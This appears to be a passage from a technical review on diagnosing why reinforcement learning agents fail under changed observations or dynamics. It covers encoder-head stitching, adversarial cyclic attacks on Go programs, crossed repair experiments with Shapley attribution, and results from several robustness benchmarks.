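*Stitching* avoids retraining by combining parts of agents that are already trained. Suppose an old driving agent scores 300 in fog, and a new one trained in fog scores 800. If the new encoder with the old head scores 780, and the old encoder with the new head scores 320, the fault is in the old encoder. With more agents, the experimenter can tabulate the scores with a row for each encoder and a column for each head. A faulty encoder should lower the scores across its row, and a faulty head should lower those in its column.

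The difficulty is that two agents rarely use the same features, even when trained the same way. One may store the car's position in its first feature and the other in its fifth. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) solves this by describing each observation by its similarity to a fixed set of example observations, called anchors. It uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers.

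For example, an observation with features (3, 4) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to two anchors with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). If another encoder rotates everything by a quarter turn, the observation becomes (−4, 3) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the similarities stay the same. A head trained on similarities can therefore work with either encoder. The anchors have to show the same situations in both environments, so the researchers recoloured images or replayed the same actions.

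R3L requires agents to train with these similarities from the start. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, work with ordinary agents that have already finished training. They use pairs of anchors to fit a map from one encoder's features x to the other's,

x′ = Rx + b,

where R is a matrix and b a list of constants. In the example, R would rotate the features back by a quarter turn.

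Both studies used a game in which a car drives around a track seen from above. The encoders came from agents trained with green, red or blue grass or with a more distant camera. Some heads came from agents trained on a different task, in which the car had to stay below a speed limit, the controls were reordered, or the agent could not choose to do nothing. Each cell gives the average score for R3L, then for semantic alignment.

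| Encoder | Green head | Red head | Blue head | Speed-limit head | Reordered-controls head | No-idle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 781 / 822 | 787 / 786 | 794 / 829 | 268 / 764 | 781 / 846 | 824 / 781 |
| Red | 810 / 859 | 776 / 807 | 803 / 809 | 476 / 824 | 790 / 838 | 817 / 853 |
| Blue | 791 / 839 | 793 / 808 | 792 / 814 | 564 / 746 | 804 / 832 | 828 / 808 |
| Distant camera | 527 / 714 | 605 / 712 | 592 / 727 | 303 / 762 | 594 / 738 | 673 / 626 |

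Without either method, the scores ranged from −49 to 351. Even a green encoder paired with the head of another green agent scored only 175, although both parts worked well in their own agents. A bad score from direct stitching therefore isn't evidence of a fault in either part.

The green–green, red–red and blue–blue cells also show how much joining lowers the score when both parts were trained on the same colour. Before any joining, ordinary agents scored 829 on green, 854 on red and 852 on blue, and R3L agents scored 832, 797 and 811. Joining parts from two such agents lowered the score by 7 to 51 points, depending on the colour and method.

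R3L's scores are unusually low in the speed-limit column, and the heads seem partly responsible. Complete R3L agents averaged only 624 on this task, compared with 996 for ordinary agents, so the heads came from weak agents. But the stitched agents scored even lower, and they scored lowest with green encoders, even though the heads had also been trained on green grass. Semantic alignment used heads from ordinary agents and scored between 746 and 824, so the low scores are mostly due to R3L rather than to driving slowly.

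The scores in the distant-camera row are low with both methods. Complete agents with this camera scored 872 with ordinary training and 820 with R3L, so the encoders evidently provide enough information for their own heads. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from joining the parts, because the studies didn't stitch a distant-camera encoder to the head of a second distant-camera agent.

Alignment errors can lower scores much more in a task that is less tolerant of mistakes. In a game where a spacecraft has to land on a platform, agents with white and red backgrounds normally scored 221 and 192. Stitching them with semantic alignment gave scores between 8 and 52, although the average similarity between the aligned features of matching frames was above 0.9. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small mismatches push the spacecraft off course and make it crash. Someone who saw only those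 scores might wrongly conclude that the stitched parts were faulty.

In the fog example, a poor alignment might reduce the score of the fog-trained encoder with the old head from 780 to 500. The old head would then appear responsible for a 280-point loss that the alignment caused. Joining the same encoder to the head of a second fog-trained agent would reveal the mistake, because the score of that combination would drop too.

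Alignment can also hide a real fault. If new lighting makes an encoder output −θ instead of θ, a map fitted to anchors in that lighting will reverse the sign, and the encoder will appear to work. Using similarity to anchors also hides the fault if the anchors come from the new lighting. Stitching with alignment is therefore better at detecting lost information than information that is preserved but encoded differently.

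### Changing the type of network in Go

Replacing the whole network with another type can test whether a weakness comes from the network's design. The best-known case involves KataGo, a superhuman Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the *cyclic attack*, in which an opponent leads the program to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. The attack also worked on several other Go programs.

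These programs probably all used convolutional networks. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can interact directly at every layer. The program learned only from games against itself and reached the level of top human players when it examined 32,768 positions per move.

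The weakness survived the switch to a transformer. The original attacker, which had never trained against the new program, still won 2.5% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. A version of the attacker trained further against the transformer won 78% of games, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, but say that a much deeper transformer or another design might do better.

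This rules out one explanation but doesn't locate the fault within the network, because the researchers trained every layer of the new program from scratch. They suspect the training method, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to handle rings correctly. They also write that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which would be a representation failure. But the early layers might encode the ring while the later ones don't use it. Retraining only the last layers on positions with rings would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

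Tseng and colleagues retrained whole convolutional networks against the attack. Over nine rounds, they alternately trained the program to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the latest program. The final program won nearly all its games against the earlier attackers when it could search ahead. They then trained a new attacker, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program, and it found another cyclic attack. It won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. As with the retrained humanoid runner of Gleave and colleagues, beating the old attackers didn't mean the fault was gone.

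## Crossed experiments that measure both causes at once

Supplying correct features and retraining the head can each recover some of an agent's lost return, but the two recoveries may overlap. For example, when new lighting reversed the sign of the pole's angle, either repair alone recovered the whole loss. Detecting this overlap requires trying both repairs, which a *factorial design* does by testing every combination of changes and repairs on the same agent.

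### The full design

The environment can have an observation perturbation, a dynamics shift, both or neither. In each condition, the experimenter tests four versions of the agent: the original, one with corrected features, one with a retrained head, and one with both repairs. That gives 16 scores. Training an agent from scratch in each condition adds four more, which mark the task limit. Behzadan and Hsu's forced-action test measured only two of these 20 scores, those of the original agent with and without a dynamics shift.

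The experimenter must decide in advance what counts as corrected features. The simplest choice is to render a clean image of the current state and pass it through the original encoder. This removes the observation perturbation, but the encoder may still make mistakes on accurate images of unfamiliar states. Removing those mistakes too requires knowing the correct features in every state. This is easiest when the encoder outputs physical quantities such as positions and speeds, as in the work of Shcherba and colleagues, because the simulator can supply them directly. The example below assumes this stricter correction.

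Each head is retrained on the features it will receive in the test. If only the head is repaired, it learns from the original encoder's output, including the errors, but if the encoder is repaired too, the head learns from correct features.

### An invented example

All the scores in this table are invented.

| Version of the agent | No change | Observation perturbation | Dynamics shift | Both changes |
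|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 65 | 75 | 30 |
| Corrected features | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Retrained head | 100 | 85 | 90 | 70 |
| Corrected features and retrained head | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| New agent trained in that condition | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |

With both changes, the original agent's return falls from 100 to 30. Corrected features raise it to 80, a gain of 50 points, and a retrained head raises it to 70, a gain of 40. Both repairs together raise it to 95, a gain of 65. The new agent also reaches 95, so 5 of the 70 lost points are due to the limit of the task itself.

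The *interaction* is the joint gain minus the two separate gains:

65 − 50 − 40 = −25.

A negative interaction means that the repairs overlap. If it were zero, their separate gains would add up. A positive interaction would mean that the repairs together achieve more than the sum of their separate gains, as in Key2Door, where neither worked alone.

The table also contains a check on the experiment. Correct features come from the simulator and don't depend on the camera, so a version that uses them should score the same with and without the observation perturbation. It scores 80 in both cases before the head is retrained and 95 in both cases afterwards. A clear difference would mean that the perturbation was still reaching the head by another route, such as a memory of earlier observations.

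### Why the two repairs overlap

The two repairs overlap where the perturbation displaces information without destroying it, because either repair can make that information usable again. Whichever repair is applied first recovers the points lost to this displacement, so the second cannot add them again.

Other points need a particular repair: correct features where information is lost, or a retrained head where the new dynamics call for different actions.

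The simplest account of the 65 recoverable points is that 25 need correct features (95 − 70), 15 need a retrained head (95 − 80), and either repair would recover the remaining 25. But the interaction is only the difference between the points that either repair could recover and the points that need both, so the same scores would result if those figures were 35 and 10. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by running all four versions from the same starting states and recording which repairs save which episodes.

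Because of the overlap, the division depends on the order of repair. Correcting the features first attributes 50 points to the encoder and 15 to the head, while retraining the head first attributes 25 to the encoder and 40 to the head. The definitions of representation failure and policy failure used here assume that the features are corrected first.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders:

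encoder: (50 + 25) / 2 = 37.5

head: (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5

These shares and the task limit of 5 points add up to the 70 lost points. In effect, the rule splits the 25 overlapping points equally.

Shapley shares measure how useful each repair is, not where the fault lies. Under the observation perturbation alone, the agent loses 35 points, and correct features recover them all, so the old head works perfectly when its input is right. A retrained head can still recover 20 points by compensating for the encoder's errors, so the Shapley value gives 25 points to the encoder and 10 to the head. The head's 10 points reflect this compensation and are not evidence of policy failure.

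### What a single percentage hides

With both changes, the encoder's Shapley share is 54% of the total loss, but the figure could be 71% or 36% depending on which part is repaired first. The Shapley share also omits what an engineer most needs to know, which is how much each repair would recover on its own. The next table shows three invented agents that all score 30 without repair and 95 with both repairs, and all have Shapley shares of 37.5 for the encoder and 27.5 for the head.

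| Agent | Score with corrected features only | Score with retrained head only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | −25 |
| B | 67.5 | 57.5 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 30 | +55 |

If an engineer could repair only one part of agent A, the encoder would be a good choice. Repairing only the encoder would achieve little for agent C, which needs both its encoder and its policy repaired. It is therefore better to report all four scores than a percentage.

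The interaction also depends on how the task is scored. Suppose a fault in the encoder and a fault in the head each give a CartPole agent a 1% chance of dropping the pole at every step. With both faults, the agent averages about 50 points out of 500. Fixing either one raises the average to about 99, and fixing both raises it to 500. The interaction is about +350, even though the faults are unrelated, because return isn't linear in the risk of a fall. Reporting the chance of failure per step alongside the return would make this clear.

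A maximum score can have the opposite effect. If either repair alone brings the agent to the 500-point maximum, adding the other cannot raise the score, so the interaction is negative even if the repairs correct different faults.

### Matching the strength of the two changes

If the observation perturbation is severe and the dynamics shift is mild, the encoder will probably look like the main problem. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate this risk with results from Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark that Gu, Shi and colleagues published in 2025. A PPO agent learned without noise to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The experimenters then added random noise to either its observations or its actions.

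| Standard deviation of the noise | Return lost with noisy observations | Return lost with noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 89% | 47% |

Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal standard deviations don't make the two disturbances equally strong. An error of 0.10 may be large for a joint angle and trivial for a joint's speed, so the comparison doesn't establish that this agent's perception is its weak point. The comparison also changes with the noise level. Raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.15 adds 12 percentage points to the loss from noisy actions and only 5 to the loss from noisy observations, partly because the agent with noisy observations had already lost most of its performance.

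Measuring how much the input changes doesn't solve the problem either. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a π0.5 model that controlled two robot arms as they put a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its normal level. A brightness change that altered the same images seven times as much barely reduced performance.

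There are several reasonable ways to match the strengths of the two changes, depending on the question. An experimenter can adjust them until each reduces the original agent's return by the same amount. This makes the repairs easier to compare but removes any information about which change the agent handles worse. Another option is to adjust them until newly trained agents lose the same return, which makes the two conditions about equally hard. For an agent that will control a real machine, the best choice may be the disturbances that the machine produces. The RobustRLlib researchers did this for two of their tests and found from hardware logs that the real robot had a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of 0.020 radians. Whatever the choice, testing several strengths will show whether the conclusion depends on it.

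### Keeping the task solvable

If the change is strong enough, no repair can help and the experiment is uninformative. Suppose the original agent's score falls from 100 to 30, and the best possible agent would score only 40 in the same condition. The task limit would then account for 60 of the 70 lost points, leaving 10 to divide between the encoder and the head.

Schott and colleagues designed reward-preserving attacks to avoid this. Under an attack with parameter α, an agent that adapts to the attack can still achieve at least a fraction α of the range between the worst and the normal achievable return. If the worst return were 20 and the normal return 100, a condition where the best agent scores 95 would preserve 94% of the range, and one where it scores 40 would preserve 25%. An experimenter could also use α to match the strengths of the observation perturbation and the dynamics shift,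 by adjusting them until both preserve the same fraction.

The best achievable return is unknown for a deep network, so the method must estimate it. Schott and colleagues use a copy of the agent that updates more slowly, and train a network to predict the copy's return under attacks of different sizes. In each state, the method finds the largest of 40 attack sizes that should still preserve the required return. It then picks the attack's size at random, usually below that limit. The estimate depends on the copy's abilities, so it may not match the return a better agent could achieve.

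They tested the method by training a HalfCheetah agent for another 30 million steps while altering its observations. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 were robust to attacks of many sizes, and α = 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size were robust mainly to that size. In the crossed experiment, a head retrained at one perturbation strength may therefore look repaired at that strength but still fail at slightly weaker or stronger ones.

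The evidence is limited to three training runs per setting, and all the deep learning experiments used observation attacks. Schott and colleagues tested changes to the dynamics only in a small grid world with a known transition rule. In that world, standard worst-case planning made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while an agent planning with α = 0.3 still reached the goal.

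Reward-preserving attacks become weaker where a mistake would do the most harm, such as on a narrow bridge. Real disturbances, such as a fogged camera or a heavy load, don't weaken there, so a diagnosis based on these attacks may miss the failures that matter most in practice.

### Training budgets and repeated runs

Correcting the features takes no training if the simulator supplies them, but retraining a head does. The two retrained heads in each condition should have the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort, or the interaction may reflect differences in training or tuning. Stopping too early can also change the interaction. Suppose that halfway through the planned training, the head with correct features already scores 95 and the head with perturbed features scores 60, giving an interaction of −15. If the second head reaches 70 by the end and the first stays at 95,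 the interaction becomes −25. Plotting the scores during training would show whether the heads had stopped improving. This check is especially important because retraining can fail for reasons unrelated to the features.

The new agent needs at least as much training as the original agent and its retrained head received in total. If the new agent still scores lower than a repaired agent, the repaired agent's score is the better estimate of what is achievable.

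An interaction is more uncertain than the average scores used to calculate it. It combines four averages, so if each has a standard error of s and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 2s, while each Shapley share has a standard error of s. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 across training runs. With five runs per average, s is about 9 and the interaction's standard error is about 18, so an interaction of −25 could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs per average, the interaction's standard error falls to about 9 and the result is reasonably clear.

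The experimenter can reduce the uncertainty by making all four versions from the same trained agent and testing them on the same episodes. Calculating the interaction separately for each original agent then cancels any differences that affect all four scores equally. RobustRLlib does part of this, with five training runs per method and 20 matched test episodes per condition. More test episodes would make the scores of those five agents more precise but wouldn't show how much a sixth agent's score might differ.

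### What existing test suites supply

The 2026 taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues is the most systematic account of what an experimenter can change. It divides one step of interaction into five components: the distribution of starting states, how a state produces an observation, how the policy runs, the transition rule and the reward rule. For example, rounding the network's numbers to fit cheaper hardware can change how the policy runs.

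The same change can have different labels in different studies. Wibowo and colleagues count a new background colour as a change in the starting state, because the background is part of the scene. They count moving lights as a change in the transition rule, and only camera changes as a change in observation. Many other researchers would classify all three as observation perturbations. When comparing results from different suites, looking at what the experimenters altered is safer than relying on the label.

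To test the five components separately, Wibowo and colleagues trained agents in a 30-by-30 grid world with ten obstacles and one goal. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one component and let the agents keep learning. For the observation change, they shifted everything in the agent's view by one cell in each direction, and cells that left one edge reappeared at the other. For the dynamics change, they made the obstacles move at every step. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

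| Algorithm | Before the change | Observation change, average afterwards | Observation change, at the end | Dynamics change, average afterwards | Dynamics change, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 96% | 44% | 61% | 80% | 91% |
| A2C | 81% | 56% | 65% | 59% | 44% |
| PPO | 73% | 76% | 90% | 46% | 40% |

The observation change hurt DQN most and the dynamics change hurt PPO most, so testing only one change would have given a misleading ranking. DQN recovered to 91% with moving obstacles, so the task was still solvable and most of PPO's failures there were avoidable.

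However, these figures mix the initial damage with later learning. PPO was still improving when the change came, which may have hidden some of the harm caused by the altered view. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate drop separately, but as a moving average over 50 episodes. One episode can change that average by at most two percentage points, so even a total collapse would look small. Testing frozen copies of the agents just after the change would give the original agent's scores for the crossed design.

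The taxonomy helps only when the experimenter knows what changed. Wibowo and colleagues say that identifying an unknown source of change from the agent's experience remains an open problem, and they illustrate the difficulty with an example. Suppose an agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left in only 30% of episodes, and the camera is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, so its first observations don't reveal the change. The mirrored motion can reveal it once the agent moves.

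Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, try to detect such problems using only an agent's stream of observations and actions. One of their measures is how uncertain the next observation remains once the current observation and action are known, and they associate a rise in it with a disruption in the environment. Another is how uncertain the current observation and action remain once the next observation is known, and they associate a rise in it with a fault in the agent. In 168 tests on HalfCheetah, their monitor detected 89% of disturbances, compared with 44% for a monitor that used only the reward.

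That comparison favours their monitor, because any of four measures could trigger it, whereas the reward monitor used only one. The proposed diagnosis is also doubtful for sensor faults, because random sensor noise makes the next observation harder to predict and so could look like a change in physics. Hafez and colleagues leave automatic diagnosis to future work.

RobustRLlib covers far more training methods, with 23 algorithms and 273 test settings in total. Its main comparison runs 20 of the algorithms in 220 settings. It freezes every algorithm before testing, as the crossed design requires. But the main comparison changes only physics and actions, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength and friction. Observation noise appears in a smaller set of 44 settings on a hopping robot.

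The benchmark also combines several changes. In one test, a robot arm pushes an object with different masses, motor strengths and joint damping, irregular timing, sensor noise and a displaced goal. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's strongest online and offline methods with each type of change separately and then with all of them. The combination lowered scores more than any single type did, and both methods fell below half their normal score. To find out whether sensor noise makes changed physics more damaging, an experimenter would need to add a run with just those two changes.

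*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to crossing two changes. It tests vision-language-action models on simulated robot tasks with altered images, with noise added to the actions, and with both. Action noise counts as a dynamics shift here because it changes what follows a chosen action, although masses and friction stay the same. The table shows success rates for some of the models.

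| Model | Rotated images | Action noise of 0.1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 41.6% | 53.6% | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 75.1% | 87.4% | 69.5% |
| RIPT-VLA | 79.0% | 84.7% | 78.2% |
| RobustVLA with gradually increasing noise | 82.8% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| RWR | 37.1% | 80.6% | 47.9% |

Two models can perform similarly under each change alone but differ when the changes are combined. OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA are within four points of each other with either rotated images or action noise alone, but almost nine points apart with both. Oddly, adding action noise to rotated images appears to raise RWR's success by almost 11 points. The runs may have differed in some other way, so these figures are not a sound basis for calculating an interaction.

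All these experiments change the environment and measure the agent as a whole. They fill in parts of the crossed design's first row, which covers the original agent, but not the rows in which the experimenter repairs the features or the head.

### Whether robustness carries over

If observation perturbations and dynamics shifts exposed the same weakness, training against one might also help with the other. The RobustRLlib results on the hopping robot give this idea some support. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomization, which trains on varied physics, did best under changed dynamics and delays. ATLA-SA, which trains a PPO agent against an adversary that falsifies its observations, did best under altered observations and also under altered actions, which it had not trained for. Chen and colleagues conclude that the change a method is meant to handle doesn't reliably predict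 where it will do best.

ATLA-SA's success with altered actions may come mostly from the memory it gives the agent, rather than from training with false observations. An agent with memory can use its recent observations and actions to detect that its movements aren't having their usual effect. Testing a PPO agent that has the memory but never faced the adversary would show how much of the benefit comes from memory and how much from adversarial training.

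Similarly, among the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested with both altered images and noisy actions, those that did well on average under one disturbance tended to do well under the other, with a correlation of about 0.83. But this correlation uses success rates, not losses from each model's normal performance, so it could simply mean that some models are better at the tasks. Comparing how much return each agent loses is a better way to measure carry-over.

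RobustVLA adds two penalties during training. One makes the model's action probabilities less sensitive to the image, and the other limits how much its average actions change from one training update to the next. Zhang and colleagues associate the first with robustness to altered images and the second with robustness to noisy actions. Removing either penalty lowered success when both disturbances were present, but this doesn't show which disturbance each penalty helped against. Training with one penalty at a time and testing each disturbance separately would show whether the first penalty also helps with noisy actions.

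Robustness to one change can fail to carry over to another even when both affect what the agent sees. Wibowo and colleagues used published results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark, to estimate how much success fell for two methods that control a simulated hand. PIE-G was more robust than SGQN to the harder colour change, with success falling by 30% compared with 64%. But it was much less robust to the harder change in camera position, with success falling by 81% compared with 43%.

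Even clear carry-over would not prove a shared cause. Suppose training with noisy observations teaches a CartPole agent to keep the pole within 2 degrees of upright instead of 6. The agent will then fail less often with a heavier cart because it has more room for error, even though neither its encoder nor its head has become better at dealing with a heavy cart.

A lack of carry-over doesn't prove that the causes are different either. An encoder might encode large leans inaccurately, and both false observations and a longer pole can produce large leans. Training with one pattern of noise might teach the agent to ignore that pattern without making its encoding of large leans more accurate. This is a practical concern, because Schott and colleagues found that training against one size of attack gave little protection against much larger or smaller attacks of the same kind.

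The crossed design tests for a shared cause more directly. In the first invented example, correct features recover all 35 points lost to the observation perturbation but only 5 of the 25 lost to the dynamics shift, so the encoder is the main problem under the first change and a minor one under the second. If correct features had recovered most of the loss in both cases, the encoder would be at fault in both, though perhaps through different errors. To check whether the errors were the same, the experimenter could retrain the encoder using only perturbed observations, keep the old head, and test the agent under the dynamics shift. If the agent improved, that would be good evidence that both losses came from the same fault in the encoder.
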